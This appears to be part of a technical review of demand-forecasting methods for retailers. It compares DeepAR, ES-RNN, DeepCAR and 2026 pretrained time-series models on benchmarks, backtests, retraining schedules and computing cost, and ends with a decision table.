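The Amazon data included products that went on sale in the weeks before the forecast. Salinas and colleagues trained only on windows with known sales for the full 52-week prediction range, so these products should have contributed nothing to training. Forecasting them therefore tested the model on new series. But the paper shows only a few example forecasts and averages the scores over all products, so the accuracy for new ones is unknown.

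M4 contestants had the history of every series they had to forecast, so ES-RNN could fit smoothing coefficients and seasonal factors to each one before the deadline. The competition therefore provides no evidence that ES-RNN's trained network would work on a series that arrived later.

Neither evaluation tested whether a model trained on one source could forecast series from another, as pretrained forecasting models must. A DeepAR model might not transfer even between two retailers that sell similar goods. If one is in Britain and the other in Australia, for example, the model would associate weeks of the year with the wrong seasons. The retailers' product categories may not match either.

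### Forecasting a new item

When a new lamp goes on sale, DeepAR can forecast its sales using its category, its age and the week of the year. It can learn from earlier launches that sales of new lamps usually rise for a month, or that they are weak in summer.

The original tests used very coarse categories. The settings that Salinas and colleagues list imply only five, each represented by 20 numbers. Without other inputs, two lamps launched in the same week would get identical forecasts on their first day, even if one went on to sell 5 units a week and the other 500. The quantiles could reflect this uncertainty, but the model could not distinguish between the lamps. Planned prices, brands or narrower categories would help if earlier launches included enough similar cases. After a few weeks, the model could use each lamp's own sales to distinguish them.

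An embedding of item identity doesn't help with a new item, because a new item has none. The forecaster could use the average of the other embeddings or copy one from a similar item, but the original tests did not include either method. A retailer that launches products every week should use category inputs, or at least check how its software handles an unknown identity.

ES-RNN has a bigger problem, because each new item with weekly sales needs 54 constants of its own. The retailer can keep the shared weights fixed and fit only these. But with eight weeks of sales, 44 of the 52 seasonal factors have no data, so the retailer would have to borrow them from similar items. Before the first sale, ES-RNN can't forecast because it has no level. Its successor ES-dRNN uses a shared network to set the smoothing coefficients, which removes part of the problem.

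### How often to retrain

Forecasting later dates of the same series also becomes harder as the model ages. Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten global models on M4's daily series, M5's sales data and the weekly sales of 15,053 products from VN1, a 2024 competition. The models included boosted trees, N-BEATS and an LSTM. Over a test period of about a year, Zanotti retrained them at intervals from one week to the whole period. Regardless of the interval, the models received the latest values as inputs for every forecast.

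Point forecast error rose by less than 5% without any retraining during the year, and some models became slightly more accurate. Forecasts for a given date also tended to change less from week to week, so a retailer would need to make fewer revisions to its orders. Exponential smoothing, by contrast, became steadily less accurate on the M5 data as the interval between refits grew. Zanotti suggests that learning across many series makes global models less sensitive to recent changes in any one series.

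Infrequent retraining hurt quantile forecasts more. For several models, quantile accuracy declined gradually as the retraining interval grew, although the loss was typically under 2% at the shorter intervals. A retailer might therefore retrain the network every month or quarter but recalibrate its quantiles more often, which takes little computing time.

The companion study *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) measured computing time and estimated the cost of each retraining schedule on the two retail data sets. According to Zanotti, it found that retraining less often saved money without harming accuracy.

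DeepAR was not among the ten models, and the LSTM ran only on VN1 because it took so long to train. All the prediction intervals came from conformal prediction, so the study doesn't show how quickly DeepAR's own distributions become outdated. Its findings also come from a fairly stable year, and last quarter's weights may be wrong if demand shifts, for example because a competitor opens nearby.

### When the process changes

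A change point is a moment when a series starts to behave differently, for example because a machine gets a new filter or a shop moves. DeepAR draws its training windows without regard to change points, so it can learn to expect sudden jumps that have no pattern.

Jungbluth and Lederer (2023), in *The DeepCAR Method*, changed only the choice of windows. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Mark the change points by hand, or find them with a statistical test for shifts in the average.
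2. Set the maximum window length to half the shortest distance between two change points.
3. Draw windows at random and reject any that contain a change point.

The table shows the root mean squared error on test data.

| Data | DeepAR | DeepCAR, changes marked by hand | DeepCAR, changes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil pollution in a shredding machine | 147.8 | 112.7 | 117.8 |
| A football team's goal difference | 25.6 | 14.9 | 18.6 |
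| One-year US Treasury rate | 5.9 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Simulated series | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

DeepCAR was better in every test, by 6–42% with changes marked by hand and 3–27% with detected ones. But each test used a single target series, so none involved a global model. For the shredding machine, the network had one LSTM layer with four units, and Jungbluth and Lederer did not tune it. A larger DeepAR trained on many machines might have learned to handle filter changes better, especially if given the maintenance dates as an input.

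The method also does not predict changes. The last filter change marked by hand was in hour 7,100 of 10,200, and the test set was 20% of the data. If the split was chronological, the test period contained no marked change, so the improvement shows that DeepCAR forecasts better in stable conditions, but not that it adapts faster after a change.

The timing of the change is crucial for the retailer. With 156 weeks of sales and 24-week windows, a change in week 100 rules out 24 of an item's 133 windows and leaves examples from both before and after. A change in week 150 rules out only seven, but every remaining window predates the change, so the model would train entirely on conditions that no longer exist. The retailer would then do better to shorten the conditioning range, widen the forecast intervals and compare the network each week with simple exponential smoothing, which can adapt within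 a few weeks if $\alpha$ is high enough.

### A test that holds out whole items

An ordinary backtest holds out the last weeks of every item. To find out whether a model works on items it has never seen, the retailer also has to hold out whole items:

1. Divide the 5,000 items at random into five groups of 1,000. Keep different sizes and colours of the same product in the same group, since they are near-copies.
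2. Pick a cutoff date. For each group, train a model on the other 4,000 items, using only sales before the cutoff.
3. Forecast the next eight weeks for the 1,000 held-out items. The model may use their sales before the cutoff as inputs, but not for training the shared weights. For ES-RNN, fit only the new items' own constants.
4. Train another model on all 5,000 items up to the same cutoff, and fit exponential smoothing to each item.
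5. Compare the three sets of forecasts on the same items and weeks.

Suppose the model's pinball loss is 15% below that of exponential smoothing on items it has trained on, and 13% below on items it has not. The shared weights then carry over well to new items, and the retailer can add items between training runs. If the loss on unseen items is instead 5% above exponential smoothing's, the model's advantage depends on having trained on the items it forecasts. The retailer should first check whether the model uses an identity embedding. Until the next training run, the retailer could forecast new items with exponential smoothing.

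Most of the held-out items will have long sales histories, so the retailer should score recent launches separately, grouped by whether they had 0, 1–4 or 5–12 weeks of sales at the cutoff. Shortening an established product's history is a poor substitute, because its sales no longer follow the pattern of a launch. The retailer can use $\rho$-risk, but not MASE, for products without a history. If few products launch before any one cutoff, the retailer can combine several cutoffs.

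The retailer can make this test harder by holding out an entire category or shop instead of random items. This is closer to using the model on another source, though the items still share a company and its customers. To test a changed process, the retailer can keep all the items and place the cutoff just before a known disruption, such as a large price rise. The disruption is only one event, however many items it affected, and the next one may look quite different.

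## Choosing between these models and the alternatives in 2026

A backtest compares only the methods the retailer includes, and in 2026 there are five main groups. Exponential smoothing and combinations such as Comb are simple and run in minutes. Boosted trees, which won M5, need hand-built inputs, such as average sales over the last four weeks. Global networks include DeepAR, N-BEATS and N-HiTS, a successor to N-BEATS that models a series at several time scales. The hybrids are ES-RNN and its successors. Pretrained forecasting models are the newest group.

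### The pretrained models

Google released TimesFM-3 in August 2026. According to *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026), the model cuts a series into patches of 32 values, converts each patch into a vector and processes the sequence with a transformer with 330 million weights. It then outputs nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, for every future step at once. Amazon's Chronos-2 is also a transformer, with 120 million weights.

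TiRex is much smaller, with 35 million weights, and is more similar to DeepAR because it is recurrent. It uses the xLSTM, an enhanced version of the LSTM cell. Its successor, described in *TiRex-2* (2026), can also use other series and covariates whose future values are known, such as planned promotions.

In October 2026 the French company Mistral released four models called Timestral. Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues (2026) trained them first on artificial series, then on a mixture of real and artificial ones. Timestral outputs 21 quantiles, from 0.01 to 0.99, so a retailer that stocks to the 0.99 quantile can get that forecast from Timestral or DeepAR, but not directly from TimesFM-3. TimesFM-3's licence also prohibits commercial use.

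The table shows how some of these models scored on two public benchmarks as of 15 October 2026, according to Petralia and colleagues. GIFT-Eval has 97 forecasting tasks, and its scores are errors relative to a seasonal naive forecast, so lower is better. The last column shows how much each model reduced quantile loss on the 100 tasks of fev-bench, so higher is better.

| Model | GIFT-Eval, MASE | GIFT-Eval, CRPS | fev-bench, reduction in quantile loss |
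|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-209M | 0.658 | 0.446 | 50.4% |
| t0-gamma | 0.661 | 0.452 | 49.4% |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.667 | 0.456 | 49.0% |
| TiRex-2 | 0.678 | 0.467 | 45.5% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.698 | 0.485 | 47.3% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.705 | 0.490 | 42.2% |
| TiRex | 0.716 | 0.489 | 42.6% |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.728 | 0.516 | 39.3% |

The ranking changes quickly. Moirai 2.0 ranked first on GIFT-Eval by MASE among models that had not seen the test data when Salesforce introduced it. Small gaps between models mean little. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) compares a new transformer with Chronos-2 on the same 97 tasks and estimates that the ratio of their errors lies between 0.987 and 1.041. With that much uncertainty, Timestral's 6% lead over Chronos-2 is probably real, but its 0.5% lead over t0-gamma could be luck.

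The October table covers only pretrained models, not DeepAR, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a retailer would gain or lose by replacing DeepAR with one of them.

### Whether the models have seen the test data

Public benchmarks may also overstate the accuracy of pretrained models. Ebrahim and colleagues cite an audit of 401 data sets used to evaluate 22 such models. Only about 6% were absent from all of the models' training data.

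Some overlap between pretraining and benchmark data is deliberate. Salesforce trained Moirai 2.0 on GIFT-Eval's training data, which is separate from the test data but comes from the same sources. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that Chronos-2 was also trained on part of it. DeepAR trains on earlier data from the same source too, so the overlap doesn't give the pretrained models an unfair advantage over it. But the scores don't show how well a pretrained model forecasts data from a source it has never seen, which is what the retailer wants to know.

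Developers may also tune their designs to a public benchmark. To counter this, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) generates new test series by strengthening features of the original ones, such as the trend or the regularity of rare events. TimesFM-3 was the most accurate model on at least five of the eight features in every benchmark used, so its high ranking does not seem to depend on familiar test series.

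Another solution is to test on data from after the models were trained. Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after TimesFM-3's documented training data ends. ARIMA had the lowest average MASE (0.540), ahead of TiRex (0.556) and TimesFM-3 (0.607), although the differences were not statistically significant. The sample is small, but the pretrained models did not show the large advantage over classical methods that public leaderboards suggest.

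### A comparison on one company's private data

Private data avoid the problem. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, used records from their employer, Field Nation, an online marketplace where businesses hire technicians for on-site work. The records cover each customer's monthly spending over the 67 months from January 2021 to July 2026. Of 5,779 customers, 1,887 had the required 13 months of history at at least one of the eight cutoffs.

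At each cutoff, Islam and Mohammed retrained the global models on earlier data only and forecast the next six months with 25 methods. This gave 11,516 cases, each one customer at one cutoff. Their main measure was the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), which resembles MASE but squares the errors before averaging, so large misses count for more. The table shows nine of the methods. The last column gives each method's average rank among the 25, where 1 would mean it was always the most accurate.

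| Method | Mean RMSSE | Median RMSSE | Mean MASE | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 0.806 | 0.523 | 0.932 | 10.44 |
| N-HiTS | 0.809 | 0.536 | 0.929 | 10.64 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.831 | 0.519 | 0.926 | 10.43 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.833 | 0.539 | 0.929 | 10.65 |
| IMAPA | 0.838 | 0.557 | 0.975 | 10.33 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.852 | 0.549 | 0.947 | 11.35 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.879 | 0.586 | 1.035 | 11.65 |
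| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.901 | 0.577 | 0.996 | 13.59 |
| Company's own method | 1.090 | 0.794 | 1.216 | 16.84 |

DeepAR had the lowest mean RMSSE, 3% below that of TimesFM 2.5. It led N-HiTS by only 0.003, and one neural network's score changed in the third decimal place when Islam and Mohammed reran everything. TimesFM 2.5 was narrowly ahead of DeepAR on MASE and median RMSSE.

The scoring also favored DeepAR and N-HiTS. They needed more history than some customers had, so their averages cover only 10,341 of the cases. The other 1,175 had short histories and may have been harder to forecast. The average positions are a fairer comparison because they use only the cases that every method could forecast. IMAPA had the best average position. It is a method for intermittent demand that forecasts a series at several levels of aggregation over time and averages the results. But gaps under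 0.37 were not statistically significant, so the first five methods in the table were tied.

DeepAR therefore did about as well as the best pretrained models of 2025 on data that none of them could have seen, but unlike TimesFM 2.5, it needed training. The comparison predates TimesFM-3 and Timestral, and it comes from a single company whose data other researchers cannot check.

Islam and Mohammed also scored prediction intervals, which they built for every method by conformal prediction from the past errors of its point forecasts. The nominal 95% intervals of the company's system covered about 92% of outcomes for customers with steady spending, but only about 74% for those with irregular spending. The method with the best point forecasts ranked eleventh on interval score. These results are a reason for caution about conformal intervals on irregular data, but they do not measure the calibration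 of DeepAR's own distribution, which was not used to build the intervals.

### How the ranking changes with the data

The best method in the marketplace depended on the type of demand. Islam and Mohammed sorted customers by how often they bought and how much the amounts varied. N-HiTS was the most accurate for customers who bought regularly in similar amounts, and DeepAR was the most accurate where the amounts varied widely, whether purchases were regular or rare. IMAPA was the most accurate for customers who bought rarely but in similar amounts, with DeepAR outside the top three. This last type, which includes the spare part that sells 5 units in some weeks and nothing in the others, accounted for only 579 of the 11,516 cases.

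The level of aggregation mattered even more. The company's own method takes spending in the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent growth. It ranked second of 19 methods at forecasting total spending across all customers, and no method beat it by a statistically significant margin. For individual customers it ranked twenty-third of 25, and 19 methods beat it by a statistically significant margin. It still fell from second to seventeenth when the comparison was limited to the same 19 methods and cutoffs at both levels.

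As with Walmart's sales in M5, random variation largely cancelled out in the total. In a typical month the total moved by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's spending moved by 32%. Almost any seasonal method can forecast such a smooth total well. DeepAR was not tested on the total, because a global model learns by pooling many series and the total is only one.

The same thing happened when Islam and Mohammed ran a smaller set of methods on monthly M5 data. The seasonal method was second of 12 for total sales and last for individual products in individual stores. Damped exponential smoothing was the most accurate method at the product level, narrowly ahead of TimesFM 2.5. They did not test DeepAR, but the result shows that pretrained models don't always beat smoothing on retail sales.

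A retailer might respond by choosing the best method for each item. Field Nation's system does roughly this, averaging the three methods that did best for each customer in the past. It achieved 55% of the improvement over the company's old method that perfect hindsight would have brought. Using DeepAR for every customer, with the old method where histories were too short, achieved 52%. Choosing separately for each customer therefore added little to the benefit of adopting any strong method.

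Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2025), in *ModelRadar*, studied a much more mixed collection of 75,797 monthly and quarterly series, 95% of them from M4. They compared 24 methods, including DeepAR, and tried 20 settings for each machine learning method. N-HiTS had the lowest average sMAPE and exponential smoothing was a close second, but the order changed with the conditions:

| Condition | Most accurate on average |
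|---|---|
| First step of the forecast | Exponential smoothing |
| Last step of the forecast | N-HiTS |
| Series with a stable level | Theta |
| Series without a stable level | N-HiTS |
| Hardest 10% of series | Simple exponential smoothing |

Classical methods also handled abnormal values better. A retailer can't fully use these last two findings, because Cerqueira and colleagues identified hard series and abnormal values by how badly a seasonal naive forecast missed them, which nobody knows in advance. The effect of the horizon is easier to use. A retailer that reorders every week has more reason to keep exponential smoothing than one that orders months ahead.

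DeepAR was not among the three best methods under any condition, although it led the marketplace comparison on mean RMSSE. One likely reason is that Field Nation's customers all buy the same kind of service, whereas M4 mixes unrelated series from many fields. DeepAR had already done poorly on M4 data in Amazon's tests. The two comparisons also used different measures and settings, so the similarity of the series may not fully explain the difference.

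### ES-RNN and the pretrained models

Neither of these comparisons includes ES-RNN. The closest available test is by Ebrahim and colleagues, who scored the forecasts Smyl submitted to M4 in 2018 alongside new forecasts from pretrained models. They used 1,000 monthly M4 series with at least ten years of history.

| Method | OWA |
|---|---|
| FFORMA | 0.831 |
| ES-RNN | 0.848 |
| TiRex | 0.855 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 |
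| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 |
| Average of Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 0.868 |
| ARIMA | 0.891 |
| Comb | 0.911 |

Eight years after the competition, ES-RNN was still slightly ahead of every pretrained model. Its lead over TiRex was less than 1%, and the differences among ES-RNN, TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 were not statistically significant in a rank-based test. The pretrained models may have seen M4 data during training, which would make ES-RNN's result more impressive. But Smyl designed ES-RNN for this competition and averaged at least 24 forecasts for each monthly series, while the pretrained models were not tuned for M4.

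The ranking of the methods depends on the length of the history. When Ebrahim and colleagues gave the methods only the last 24 months of each series, TiRex had a MASE of 1.027, compared with 1.096 for the best classical combination and 1.175 for ARIMA. With 48 months, the combination caught up with TiRex. Their simulations suggest that this is because automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing almost always chose a nonseasonal model when they had only two seasonal cycles. With at least four cycles, ARIMA was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on series that followed a seasonal ARIMA process. The retailer's 156 weeks contain three cycles, which is between the two cases. The test with short histories did not include ES-RNN.

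The simulations also exposed two weaknesses in pretrained models. On one series that had levelled off near 200, TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by step 48, so long horizons need a separate check. For items that sell rarely and without any pattern, its point forecasts were close to zero because the median was, and a retailer that ordered on that basis would keep running out. Its quantile forecasts for these items were slightly worse than the quantiles of past sales, so a backtest for spare parts should include that simple method.

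### What combining models costs

Forecasters usually combine several models to guard against picking the wrong one. In *The cost of ensembling*, Zanotti (2025) measured the extra computation this takes on the M5 and VN1 sales data. Zanotti trained up to ten global models, not including DeepAR, and averaged the forecasts of two to five of them, choosing either the most accurate or the fastest. The table compares the best single model with the average of the two most accurate models.

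| Data and method | RMSSE | Quantile loss | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5, XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.739 | 0.246 | 4.3 hours |
| M5, average of two | 0.741 | 0.244 | 16.6 hours |
| VN1, feed-forward network | 1.554 | 0.806 | 16 minutes |
| VN1, average of two | 1.478 | 0.826 | 37 minutes |

Zanotti's conclusion that ensembles consistently improve accuracy holds against most of the single models, but the results against the best one are mixed. On M5, averaging two models took almost four times as long and barely changed either score. On VN1, it reduced RMSSE by 5% but made the quantile forecasts slightly worse. Zanotti also chose the most accurate models after seeing the test results, so a forecaster who had to choose beforehand might gain less.

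Larger ensembles added little. On VN1, adding a random forest as the fourth model multiplied the computing time by eight and slightly increased the error. Most users may therefore not need to average dozens of forecasts as ES-RNN does, although Zanotti combined different kinds of model and ES-RNN combines many versions of one.

Zanotti estimates that, at $3.50 per hour of computing, an average ensemble would cost a retailer with 200,000 products in 5,000 stores about $2.25 million with frequent retraining and $500,000 with none. The cost per series is small, but this retailer has a billion series. At the same hourly price, running the average ensemble on M5's roughly 30,000 series costs about $64. For a retailer with 5,000 items, the computing bill is negligible, and the staff time needed to maintain several models matters more.

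Pretrained models take even less computation to run. Petralia and colleagues report that the second-smallest Timestral model forecasts 24 series a second on one processor core. At that rate, 5,000 items would take about three and a half minutes.

### A decision table

Each row of the table covers one feature of the forecasting problem. Most retailers will match several rows, and the methods that appear in more than one are the natural candidates for a backtest.

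| Situation | Methods to try first | Evidence | Evidence that is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One series, or a few | Exponential smoothing, a combination, a pretrained model | No method significantly beat a simple seasonal rule on Islam and Mohammed's market total | Tests on many different single series |
| Hundreds or thousands of related series | DeepAR, N-HiTS, a pretrained model | They tied on Islam and Mohammed's 1,887 customers | DeepAR against TimesFM-3 or Timestral |
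| Many unrelated series | N-HiTS, ES-RNN, a combination | N-HiTS led overall in Cerqueira and colleagues' tests, where DeepAR never made the top three | ES-RNN on data newer than M4 |
| Two seasonal cycles of history or fewer | A pretrained model | TiRex's error was 6% below the best classical combination's in Ebrahim and colleagues' test with 24 months | Weekly data with short histories |
| New items with no sales | DeepAR with category inputs | Amazon's test data included new products | A separate accuracy score for them |
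| Counts with many zeros | Quantiles of past sales, IMAPA, DeepAR with a count or Tweedie output | IMAPA led for Islam and Mohammed's intermittent customers | DeepAR with a count output against pretrained models |
| Prices and promotions known in advance | Boosted trees, DeepAR, Chronos-2, Timestral | Boosted trees won M5, and networks based on DeepAR came third | DeepAR and pretrained models given the same covariates |
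| Totals over several weeks | DeepAR, PathFM, quantiles joined by a copula | Shuffling DeepAR's paths raised the 0.9-risk of nine-week totals by 10% | DeepAR's paths against PathFM's |
| Little computing power | Exponential smoothing, a small pretrained model | Petralia and colleagues' timings on ordinary processors | Accuracy of the smallest models on retail sales |
| Data that must stay private | DeepAR, or a pretrained model with downloadable weights | TimesFM 2.5 held up on Islam and Mohammed's private data | Results from a second company |

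A model that accepts covariates may not forecast better with them. When Ebrahim and colleagues gave TimesFM-3 the month of the year as a covariate on simulated seasonal data, its error rose in seven of eight cases. The retailer should therefore test any model that accepts covariates both with and without them.

The evidence is weakest for ES-RNN. Its only comparison with current pretrained models uses point forecasts from 2018 on long monthly series. Nobody seems to have retrained it on sales data to compare it with Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 or Timestral, or compared its prediction intervals with theirs. A retailer with weekly data would have to run that test itself. DeepAR and a pretrained model are worth trying first, because ES-RNN had weak weekly results in M4 and needs 54 constants for every item.
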